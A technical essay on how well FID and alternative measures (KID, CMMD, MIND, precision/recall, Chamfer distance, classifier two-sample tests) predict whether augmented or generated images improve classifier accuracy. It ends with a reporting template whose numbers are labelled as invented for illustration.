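A classifier may learn the wrong patterns if augmented images differ too much from the photographs it will meet in use. Faster AutoAugment, a method for choosing augmentation policies, therefore uses a second network to estimate the distance between augmented and original images, and favours policies that keep this distance small and the classes recognisable. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* similarly claims that "low FID of generated data leads to high clean and robust accuracy".

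Kua and Song give the argument a mathematical form. Let $P$ be the distribution of real labelled images and $G$ the distribution of the added ones, with $\alpha$ added images for every real one. Suppose that training could find the best available classifier for this mixture. Its error rate on real images would then exceed the lowest achievable error rate by at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G).$$

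Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ give to any event. It lies between 0 and 1. Their bound for finite training sets adds several terms, one of which shrinks as the training set grows. Extra images may therefore do more harm the further they are from real images, but they may also help by making the training set larger.

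The bound limits how much harm distant images can do, but it does not imply that they cause this harm or that the closest images help most. FID also measures a different distance from the one in the bound, as Kua and Song note.

### Stylised images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested whether the lowest FID leads to the best classifier. They started with a million images from a diffusion model and gave some of them the style of randomly chosen paintings. The style transfer uses the VGG-19 network to extract features from the image and the painting, replaces the mean and standard deviation of each of the image's feature channels with those of the painting, and uses a decoder to turn the result back into an image.

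Siedel and colleagues expected that giving generated images a painting's style would raise FID, because it changes means and variances in a network that, like Inception, was trained on ImageNet. The table shows the FID between the generated images and the original dataset as the share of generated images with a painting's style increases.

| Share stylised | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
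| 0% | 2.52 | 3.32 | 17.67 |
| 10% | 3.56 | 3.27 | 13.99 |
| 20% | 5.97 | 4.53 | 13.94 |
| 40% | 13.32 | 9.55 | 16.28 |
| 50% | 18.05 | 13.06 | 18.47 |
| 80% | 36.06 | 27.46 | 28.87 |
| 100% | 52.03 | 41.12 | 39.12 |

On CIFAR-10, FID at first grew more slowly than the share of augmented images, as expected for a partly augmented set. On TinyImageNet, stylising a fifth of the images lowered FID, although the fully stylised set was much further from the originals than the unstylised one. The stylised and unstylised images may have differed from the originals in opposite ways, so mixing them would have partly cancelled the differences in mean and covariance.

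The training sets with the lowest FID did not produce the best classifiers. On CIFAR-100, with 70% generated images in the training data, the lowest FID was 3.27, but accuracy on ordinary test images peaked at an FID of 9.55, when 40% of the generated images were stylised. Accuracy on test images corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage peaked at an FID of 13.06, when 50% were stylised. In a TinyImageNet test with only generated training images, accuracy on ordinary images peaked when 80% of the training images were stylised, and accuracy on corrupted images peaked when all of them were.

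Extra training cannot explain these peaks, because Siedel and colleagues kept the number of images per pass constant. They argue that the peaks occur because generated pictures have convincing shapes but flawed textures, which style transfer replaces with arbitrary ones. The best share to stylise was generally higher for generated pictures than for originals, which supports this explanation.

But flawed textures are probably not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100, adding style transfer to a recipe with generated images raised ordinary accuracy from 80.26% to 81.25% and accuracy on corrupted images from 51.96% to 63.69%. Without generated images, the gains were slightly larger, even though there were no generated textures to repair. Ordinary accuracy rose from 77.43% to 78.94%, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 48.84% to 62.27%. Greater variety in the training images could explain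 both results.

The experiment shows that the share of the training set to stylise should not be chosen by minimising FID. It does not show that FID is useless for choosing between generators, which is what the original claim was about. But FID also predicted robust accuracy poorly when *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* compared seven generators.

### Conventional augmentation and generated images

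Kua and Song compared conventional augmentation (RandAugment, crops and flips) with four generators trained only on the classifier's training set. They added either augmented or generated images to the real training set and trained four kinds of network on the combined data. The table shows the change in CIFAR-10 test accuracy, in percentage points, when they added one image per real image.

| Added images | FID | ResNet-18 | ViT | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-V2 |
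|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP-SDE (diffusion) | 6.7 | −0.41 | +3.65 | +2.84 | +4.24 |
| Flow matching | 9.3 | −0.54 | +3.30 | +2.59 | +4.38 |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 11.0 | −0.34 | +3.38 | +2.89 | +3.80 |
| Conventional augmentation | 37.5 | +0.26 | +2.16 | +2.06 | +3.25 |
| Variational autoencoder | 113.9 | −1.47 | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

FID roughly predicts how the additions rank for three of the four networks. The three generators with low FIDs helped most, conventional augmentation helped somewhat less, and the autoencoder hardly changed accuracy. The sizes of the gains do not follow FID, though. Conventional augmentation had more than three times the FID of DDPM but gave ConvNeXt-V2 most of the gain that DDPM did. ResNet-18, the most accurate of the four, improved only with conventional augmentation.

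Kua and Song varied the number of added images up to eight per real image. They conclude that conventional augmentation achieved most of the largest gains when the number of training steps was the same. Adding images also lengthened training, so part of every gain over the real images alone may come from the extra steps, but comparisons between the rows of the table are fair.

FID was an even worse predictor of accuracy on DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images. Conventional augmentation had an FID of 132.5 and raised accuracy, while DDPM, with an FID of 33.3, lowered it the most. One class makes up two thirds of the real images, whereas every added set had equal numbers of images from each class. This difference probably raised all the FIDs, but it does not explain why conventional augmentation raised accuracy and DDPM lowered it.

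How much an added set helps also depends on how many real images the classifier has. With only 9,000 real CIFAR-10 images, all five additions improved ResNet-18's accuracy. Conventional augmentation raised it from 84.20% to 87.25%, and even the autoencoder raised it by half a point. With 45,000 real images, four of the five additions lowered accuracy. No measure of the distance between two image sets can capture this, because that distance does not depend on how much the classifier still has to learn.

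### A lower bound on the distance from classifiers

Nobody can compute the total variation distance directly for images, but a classifier can show that it is at least a certain size. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 5% of real images and 15% of generated ones. The event "the classifier is wrong" then has a probability of 0.05 under one distribution and 0.15 under the other, so the distance must be at least 0.10. In general, for any classifier $f$ with error rates $R_P(f)$ and $R_G(f)$,

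$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)\ \ge\ |R_P(f)-R_G(f)| .$$

Kua and Song measured such gaps for 36 classifiers and took the largest, using the ordinary test set and about 5,000 new images from each generator. The result also reflects wrong labels, which FID does not measure. If a generator draws a 7 when asked for a 1, a classifier that correctly identifies the 7 will be marked wrong.

| Generator | FID, CIFAR-10 | Lower bound, CIFAR-10 | FID, MNIST | Lower bound, MNIST |
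|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP-SDE | 6.7 | 0.03 | 8.0 | 0.14 |
| Flow matching | 9.3 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| DDPM | 11.0 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.13 |
| Variational autoencoder | 113.9 | 0.77 | 20.9 | 0.03 |

FID and accuracy give the same ranking for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST. The autoencoder's digits had by far the highest FID, perhaps because they were blurry, but the classifiers' error rates on them were close to those on real digits. Adding them to the training set hardly affected accuracy, while adding digits from DDPM and VP-SDE slightly lowered it in most cases. These effects were small because every network was already almost perfect on MNIST.

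Generators with a larger lower bound tended to help less on five of the six datasets. This is better evidence that distance matters than the FIDs provide, but some of the same test errors went into both the lower bound and the accuracy gain, which could account for part of the relationship. A small gap can also hide a large distance if the classifiers make equally many mistakes on both kinds of image, and taking the largest of 36 noisy gaps makes the estimate slightly too high.

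Even a correct distance would not predict the gains. Adding one image for each of 45,000 real ones lowers the sample-size term of the bound by about 0.0024 at a 95% confidence level, ignoring constants. A total variation distance of 0.03 adds 0.03 to the bound, over ten times as much. Together, these terms suggest that VP-SDE images would reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, yet three of the four networks gained between 2.8 and 4.2 points. Kua and Song therefore use the bound to explain trends, not to predict the size of a gain.

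### A retinal study in which lower FID helped

*Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric for Augmenting Small Dataset Retinal Image Segmentation* (Wallace, Heng and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that added images improve accuracy more when they are closer to the real ones. The researchers trained a network to mark areas of fluid in retinal scans, starting with 650 real scans. They added scans generated by GANs of varying quality, as well as flipped, blurred or noisy copies of the real scans. They repeated the training at least 30 times for each comparison and measured the overlap between predicted and expert markings on a scale from 0 to 1.

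Generated scans with a high FID gave almost no improvement, however many the researchers added. A set with a moderate FID helped at first, but helped much less once the training set had grown to about 1,000 scans. The set with the lowest FID gave the largest gain and kept it as its share of the training data increased.

Wallace and colleagues then fitted curves to the relationship between FID and improvement. For generated scans, the evidence favoured a curve with a single peak. Based on their fitted values, the peak lies at an FID between 93 and 109, depending on how many scans they added. When they nearly doubled the training set, the fitted improvement was 0.006 at an FID of 257, 0.057 at about 95 and 0.032 at 57.5. Lowering a very high FID therefore helped in this experiment, but lowering it past the peak may not have.

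The researchers suspect that generators with lower FIDs had partly memorised their training scans, so their output contained little new information. This is plausible with only 650 scans. But there is little evidence at low FIDs, and the researchers recommend testing generated sets with FIDs below 50.

Conventional augmentations followed a different curve, which peaked at an FID between 2 and 23, so the same FID did not imply the same benefit for both kinds of image. The relationship was also weaker, since a flat line fit the results about as well as the peaked curve when the added images numbered 25% or 50% of the original set. These fits used only six conventional sets, four of which were different strengths of blur. A team that uses only crops, colour changes and noise therefore has little reason, based on this study, to choose among them by FID.

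### Closeness to each source image

Researchers can also measure how far each added image lies from the picture it came from. Le, Mittal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hummingbird*, using the average distance between CLIP features. The generator receives a reference picture and a text, and aims to produce a visibly different picture that keeps the details mentioned in the text. Unlike FID, this measure compares pairs of images rather than two sets.

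They also used each method's images to adjust a classifier's text prompts at test time, without retraining its weights. The two tasks were ordinary ImageNet classification and recognising what a person is doing with an object, such as riding a bicycle.

| Source of added images | Distance to reference | ImageNet accuracy | Interaction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 15.80 | 59.4% | 66.6% |
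| Image translation | 21.89 | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Image variation | 36.37 | 60.8% | 57.3% |
| Textual inversion | 36.84 | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Hummingbird | 36.94 | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Generation from a text description | 37.22 | 61.2% | 67.4% |

Methods whose images stayed close to their references did fairly well. Image translation, which adds some noise to a picture and lets a diffusion model remove it, came second on ImageNet. On the interaction task, image translation and RandAugment beat two methods whose images were much further from the references. But closeness was not necessary for a high score, since Hummingbird scored highest on both tasks with images more than twice as far from the references as RandAugment's.

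Four methods had almost the same FID, between 36 and 37.5, but their accuracy on the interaction task ranged from 56.0% to 68.7%. Le and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a method preserves the details that matter for the task. If a method turns a picture of someone riding a bicycle into one of the person standing beside it, the label is wrong, whatever the new picture's distance in feature space. The experiment involved adjustment at test time, so the result may not apply to training a classifier from scratch.

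### Distance to the images that matter

An FID against the original set also doesn't depend on the images the classifier will be used on. Suppose one feature has an average of 0 in the original images and 3 in the test images, with the same spread in both. One augmentation raises the average to 3 and another lowers it to −3, both without changing the spread. Both augmented sets have an FID of 9 to the original set, but their FIDs to the test images are 0 and 36.

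Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, studied a case where this difference is essential. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures in one style, such as photographs, and tested it on the same classes in other styles, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches. They created extra training images by redrawing each training picture in the other styles with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

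Averaged over the four possible training styles, accuracy was 62.0% without extra augmentation, 62.6% with RandAugment, 58.2% with Mixup and 76.4% with the redrawn pictures. Turning a photograph into a sketch moves it far from the original photographs, probably much further than RandAugment does, but brings it closer to the test sketches. Choosing images for their low FID to the training photographs would therefore exclude the ones that improved accuracy most.

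The obvious remedy is to compute FID against images like those the classifier will be used on. These images need no labels, but they must be separate from the final test images so that using them to choose an augmentation does not inflate the test result. Mintun and colleagues proposed a distance from corruptions to augmentations that follows the same idea.

But closeness to the test images cannot be the full explanation. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment without redrawing any pictures in the test style, average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%. Leaving out that style lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 57.5% for networks trained on photographs but raised it from 73.8% to 80.6% for those trained on sketches. Training on several other styles apparently made the networks rely less on style in general.

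The choice of test images matters for the stylised sets too. Siedel and colleagues found that the best accuracy on corrupted images generally required a higher share of stylised training images than the best accuracy on clean ones. How far an augmentation should move the training set from the originals can therefore depend on whether the test images are clean or corrupted.

### Affinity and diversity

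Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues explain the benefit of an augmentation by two quantities. To measure affinity, they train a network $m$ on clean images and compare its accuracy $A$ on augmented validation images with its accuracy on the same images before augmentation:

$$\text{affinity}=A(m,\text{augmented validation images})-A(m,\text{clean validation images}).$$

An affinity of 0 means the augmentation does not affect the network's accuracy, and a strongly negative value means the network is much less accurate on the altered images. The drop of more than 15 points on images with a Cutout square is an affinity below −15.

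Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained on the augmented images. A high loss means the network has not fit all the variations. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted which augmentations would raise test accuracy, but the two together did. The best augmentations were high in both.

This helps explain the conflicting results on distance. A slightly blurred copy of a retinal scan has high affinity but adds little diversity, because it is almost the same picture. Images with heavy noise can be hard to fit, but if the noise hides the object, the network learns little that it can use on clean images. Style transfer with many paintings probably lowers affinity and increases diversity, so it works best when only some of the images are stylised.

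FID cannot separate affinity from diversity. Suppose one training recipe makes a single altered copy of each photograph and reuses it throughout, while another applies the same random operations anew in every pass. Both have the same affinity and, in any single pass, about the same FID. But the first has lower diversity, because the network can memorise the fixed copies. Shuffling the labels leaves FID at 0 but sharply lowers affinity.

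Affinity is also related to the lower bound that Kua and Song estimate from classifiers. Both compare a classifier's error rates on two sets of images, so the size of the affinity, written as a fraction, is a lower bound on the total variation distance between clean and augmented images, apart from sampling error. The distance for Cutout images is therefore at least about 0.15, yet training on them improved accuracy. This bound is larger than those for all the CIFAR-10 generators except the autoencoder.

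Both quantities have drawbacks. Affinity depends on the network and its earlier training, so a network that has already seen random crops will have a higher affinity for them. Diversity can be high without useful variety, because wrong labels and Mixup's blended labels also increase the training loss. Measuring diversity also requires training a network with the augmentation, and the team can then measure that network's accuracy on held-out images directly.

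The team could test whether FID predicts accuracy in its own setting, but four augmented sets are too few. Even if FID and accuracy were unrelated, four sets would show a perfect inverse ranking one time in 24. Testing each augmentation at five or six strengths would give over 20 points. The team should keep the number of training steps the same and train several networks at each strength. It should also plot a separate curve for each kind of augmentation, because Wallace and colleagues found that one curve did not fit both of their augmentations. If the best strength comes at a different FID for each augmentation, no single FID would work as a target for all of them.

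## Measures to report beside FID

No single replacement removes all of FID's faults. With a different network, FID still summarizes each set of images by only the mean and covariance of its features, and a different distance computed on the same features still misses any differences they don't capture. Other measures provide information that no whole-set distance can, such as which images are unusual or whether any difference between the sets is detectable.

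### Distances between whole sets

Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced, keeps the Inception features but replaces the Fréchet distance with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two feature vectors:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] .$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two different originals, and $y$ and $y'$ are two different augmented images. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. KID's kernel is $(x^\top y/d+1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. The cube makes KID sensitive to skewness as well as to the mean and covariance.

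Kernel Inception Distance (KID) has an unbiased estimator if the two sets are independent. Augmented images depend on their source images, so a disjoint half of the training set is a better reference than the sources. KID between the CIFAR-10 training and test sets was close to 0 with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. The computation KID requires grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging over several small samples.

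KID is 0 when two distributions agree in all moments up to the third. Chen matched a two-cluster set to the mean and covariance of real Inception features. KID between this set and the real features was −0.0003, compared with 0.0001 between two real samples, so KID, like FID, did not detect the difference.

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) introduces CMMD, which replaces FID's Inception features with CLIP features and its Fréchet distance with the squared MMD, multiplied by 1,000. It uses the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ with a bandwidth $\sigma$ of 10. With this kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between the feature distributions. Computing MMD for 30,000 vectors of 2,048 features took 0.07 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance.

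Jayasumana and colleagues compared an image generator with a version of it that they stopped early. Human raters preferred the full version's picture for 92.5% of prompts. The full version also had the better (lower) CMMD, at 0.721 against 0.951 for the stopped version, but its FID (21.40 against 18.42) and KID (0.0105 against 0.0080) were worse. KID does not assume Gaussian features, so its failure suggests that the Inception features caused the problem.

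However, CMMD can come close to comparing only the feature means. Software often scales CLIP vectors to length 1, so the squared distance between any two of them is at most 4. This is much smaller than $2\sigma^2=200$, so the kernel is almost exactly $1-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/200$, and CMMD is about $10\,\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2$. An augmentation that only shrank the spread of the features, as Mixup does in the linear case, would barely change CMMD. Jayasumana and colleagues found that the bandwidth $\sigma$ had little effect on the trends they studied, but Jia and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen bandwidth can greatly increase the number of images needed to detect a shift. The team should report $\sigma$ and any scaling, and repeat the calculation with a smaller $\sigma$.

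The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features replaces FID's Inception network with DINOv2 but keeps the same formula, so it still has FID's sampling bias and compares only means and covariances. Stein and colleagues recommend it because DINOv2 usually responds to the structure of the whole image as well as its important objects, while CLIP responds mostly to a few main objects. DINOv2 was trained with random crops, flips and colour changes, so the distance may understate the effect of those augmentations.

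Fréchet distances computed with another network's features are on a different scale from FID. To compare shifts across networks, the team can divide the distance between the means by the square root of the original set's total variance, as in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026). With DINOv2 features, that ratio grew as the brightness change in a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 increased.

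The network that measures the distance should not be one that helped make the images. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports that its method had the lowest DINOv2 distance in all nine settings but the lowest CMMD in only eight. In the remaining setting, the generator worked in a space built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent measure there. CMMD has the same problem when a team filters generated images with CLIP, because it uses CLIP features.

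Changing the network or the distance does not remove the influence of the reference set. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that results still varied with the reference dataset when KID replaced the Fréchet distance or DINOv2 replaced Inception.

Monge Inception Distance (MIND), the proposal by Berthet and colleagues, keeps Inception but avoids the Gaussian fit. It projects both sets onto a random direction $u$, sorts the projected values and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. This gives the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance in one dimension. MIND averages it over up to 1,000 directions and multiplies by $3d$:

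$$\mathrm{MIND}=3d\;\mathbb{E}_u\big[W_2^2(u^\top x,\;u^\top y)\big].$$

Berthet and colleagues chose the factor $3d$ so that MIND values would resemble FIDs on ImageNet, but the two measures are not interchangeable. If an augmentation moves every feature vector by the same amount, MIND is three times the FID. In the earlier example where a correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8, MIND is about 2.25 and FID is 1.6.

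MIND needs about 5,000 images, and at that size the calculation is more than 100 times faster than FID's. In the ordering tests where it beat FID, it did no better than MMD with a Gaussian kernel. MIND was also harder to manipulate than FID. When Berthet and colleagues adjusted 4,096 copies of one image to match the mean and covariance of real features, FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value and MIND to 31.1%.

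In theory, MIND is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, but a projection onto a random direction mixes so many features that it can hide their individual shapes. In the earlier counterexample, 2,048 independent features are normal in one set and uniform in the other. Almost every projection of either set is close to normal, so MIND would be about 0.0002, although the actual squared distance is about 93.

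| Measure | Small-sample bias | Restriction to mean and covariance | Inception's blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| KID | Removed | Reduced: adds third moments | Kept |
| CMMD | Removed | Removed in principle, depends on bandwidth | Replaced by CLIP's |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | Kept | Kept | Replaced by DINOv2's |
| MIND | Reduced | Removed in principle, weak for some shapes | Kept |

### The kind of difference

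A whole-set distance does not show whether the augmented set contains unusual images or lacks some of the original variety. Precision and recall are meant to separate these cases. Each original's feature vector is the centre of a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the originals. Precision is the share of augmented images inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the same measure with the two sets swapped, so it is the share of originals inside at least one ball around an augmented image.

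Density and coverage use only the balls around the original images. Density is the number of balls that contain each augmented image, averaged over the augmented images and divided by $k$, so it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one augmented image.

All four measures depend on the size of the balls. When Vashist and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 10 on the same 10,000 generated images, precision rose from 0.52 to 0.95 and coverage from 0.50 to 1.00. An unusual original worsens the problem because its nearest neighbours are far away, which makes its ball huge. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) gives an example in which such a ball kept precision at 1. *Position* (2025) reports that every existing measure of this kind failed many simple sanity checks.

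Vashist and colleagues propose Chamfer distance, which uses the distances themselves. Chamfer fidelity is the average distance from an augmented image to its nearest original, and Chamfer coverage is the average distance from an original to its nearest augmented image. Lower is better for both. When they added increasing noise to 5,000 pictures, precision stayed at 1.00 or just below, while Chamfer fidelity rose from 31.38 to 34.96. But the reference set contained each picture's own source, so a noisy copy could easily stay inside a ball around a reference image. Precision might respond better if the reference set shared no pictures with the set being tested.

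Their comparison of ImageNet generators shows how much the measures can disagree. All columns except FID use DINOv2 features.

| Generator | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | Precision | Recall | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 108.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.14 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
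| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88.12 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 384.37 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.50 | 59.99 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID, but DiT-XL/2 scores clearly better on every other measure. Priming-L scores better than DiT-XL/2 on the DINOv2 distance but worse on both Chamfer distances. Vashist and colleagues treat this disagreement as evidence against the DINOv2 distance, but the comparison includes no human ratings that could show which ranking is right.

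Chamfer distance also depends on sample size. With real ImageNet photographs as the candidates, Chamfer coverage fell from 10.57 to 9.56 as their number rose from 10,000 to 50,000. A loss of variety can also lower both Chamfer distances. If the 2,048 features were independent standard Gaussians, a new photograph would typically lie about 64 units from any given original, but an equal blend of two other photographs would lie about 55 units away. By both distances, the blends would seem closer to the originals than new photographs are. Real features are strongly correlated, which probably makes the effect smaller, but a Chamfer distance below the baseline is still a reason to check the total variance.

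### Single images

Chamfer fidelity averages per-image distances, so the team can also sort the augmented images by distance and look at both ends of the list. A large distance can simply mean that the dataset has few images like that one. The right comparison is therefore the range of distances for unaugmented images that are not in the reference set.

An OOD detector gives each image a score, which need not be a distance. The detector by Mirzaei and colleagues has an extra class for outliers and scores each image by the probability it assigns to that class. Such a score depends on the outliers used to train the detector. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the training outliers of two earlier detectors with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise, the detectors became noticeably worse at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

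*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests detectors on known examples using AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

### Any detectable difference

The team can use a classifier two-sample test to find out whether the two sets differ in any detectable way. They label the originals 0 and the augmented images 1, train a classifier to predict the label on part of the data, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 10,000 held-out images, half from each set, an accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level.

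The accuracy also has a meaning as a distance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) proves that if $a^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, the total variation distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=2\big(a^\star-\tfrac12\big).$$

Any other classifier gives a lower bound, so an accuracy of 60% means that the distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. A classifier that works on pixels doesn't rely on the Gaussian summary or Inception's features, so it can detect differences that they miss, though it misses others.

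The test ranks augmentations poorly because a classifier can reach near-perfect accuracy by detecting trivial traces. Padding leaves a black strip on 80 of the 81 possible CIFAR-10 crops, so if no original image had one, a classifier using only the strip would be right 99.4% of the time. The total variation distance would be at least 0.988, close to its maximum of 1, even though this is one of the mildest augmentations in use.

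The originals and the augmented images should come from different photographs, and both sources of a blend must fall on the same side of the split between training and held-out images. Otherwise, the classifier can recognise individual photographs, which makes its accuracy too high or too low.

A classifier accuracy near 50% can mean that the augmented and original sets are alike or that the classifier is weak. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025), in *Conformal C2ST*, reduce this problem by ranking each augmented image's score among the scores of held-out originals. They then test whether the ranks are uniform, as they should be if the distributions are the same. In their example, two Gaussians lie half a standard deviation apart. Moving the threshold two standard deviations from its best position lowers the accuracy from 59.9% to 51.4% but doesn't change the order of the scores. The ordinary test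 quickly lost power as they moved the threshold, while the rank test did not. Ranks don't help if the classifier relies entirely on the wrong property.

A team can also turn a distance into a test by shuffling. The team pools the two sets, randomly reassigns the images to two sets many times, and checks how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. Chen's measure, ZID, combines six kernel and graph statistics in this way and can also show whether the second set is more or less spread out than the first. Chen optimised 512 noise images to match the Inception mean and covariance of real photographs. By FID, the noise was closer to the reference than real photographs were (24.7 compared with 58.6). ZID was 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for the photographs, and none of 499 shuffles gave a value as high as 17.2.

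Tests of this kind can still miss small or subtle changes. In the experiments in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), two standard tests typically detected the change with 200 images when all the images were rotated, shifted and zoomed. When only 10% of the images were changed, neither test typically detected it at any sample size tried. Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect, and a test that checks one feature at a time missed them at every sample size.

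### A reporting template

The team with four versions of CIFAR-10 can put these measures in one table, with a disjoint half of the training set as the reference. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A real table would give the mean and standard deviation over repeated splits.

| Set compared with the reference half | FID (mean + covariance term) | KID × 1,000 | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | Variance ratio | Coverage | Classifier accuracy | Images flagged |
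|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched half | 3.2 (0.0 + 3.2) | 0.0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 50.1% | 5.0% |
| Untouched half, saved and reloaded | 3.2 (0.0 + 3.2) | 0.0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 49.9% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.0 (13.0 + 16.0) | 15.0 | 820 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 93% | 58% |
| Crops and flips | 24.0 (11.0 + 13.0) | 12.0 | 130 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 99% | 7% |
| Colour changes | 9.0 (3.5 + 5.5) | 3.5 | 190 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 83% | 9% |
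| Mixup, $\alpha=1$ | 15.0 (7.0 + 8.0) | 6.5 | 460 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 92% | 12% |
| Adversarial noise | 4.1 (0.4 + 3.7) | 0.4 | 90 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 98% | 6% |

The variance ratio is the total variance of the Inception features divided by that of the reference half. Coverage is computed with $k=5$, which gives about 0.97 for two samples from the same distribution. The last column is the share of images beyond a threshold that flags 5% of separate, untouched photographs.

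The top three rows are controls. The untouched half supplies the baseline for every column. For FID, this baseline can be high. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an FID of 115.1 between two sets of 100 images from one generator, with identical settings but different random seeds. Slightly changing one setting gave an FID of only 54 to 58, probably because the seeds stayed the same. The saved and reloaded half tests the image processing. CIFAR-100 tests whether the detector recognises images that are OOD by class.

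In the invented results, adversarial noise has an FID just above the baseline, but a classifier tells the adversarial images from the originals with 98% accuracy. These results would justify writing that the classifier separated the two sets almost perfectly, although the mean and covariance of their Inception features barely differed. It would be wrong to call the two distributions nearly identical.

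The ranking of crops and Mixup depends on the network. The team could write: "Crops moved the training set further than Mixup in Inception features, but less far in DINOv2 features." To check whether the crops' black padding explains the difference, it could repeat the measurement without the padding. Until the team knows the reason, it should not claim that either augmentation moves the set further in general.

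From the Mixup row, a paper can also report more specifically that Mixup reduced the total variance of the Inception features by 30%, and that the detector flagged 12% of the blends, compared with 5% of untouched photographs. These results do not justify calling the Mixup set out-of-distribution (OOD), since the detector did not flag 88% of the blends. Some of those blends could still be OOD, because the detector also did not flag 42% of the CIFAR-100 images.

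Below the table, the team should list the settings each measure needs beyond those for FID: the kernel and bandwidth for KID or CMMD, the number of directions for MIND, $k$ for coverage, the training data and threshold for the detector, and the architecture and data split for the classifier.
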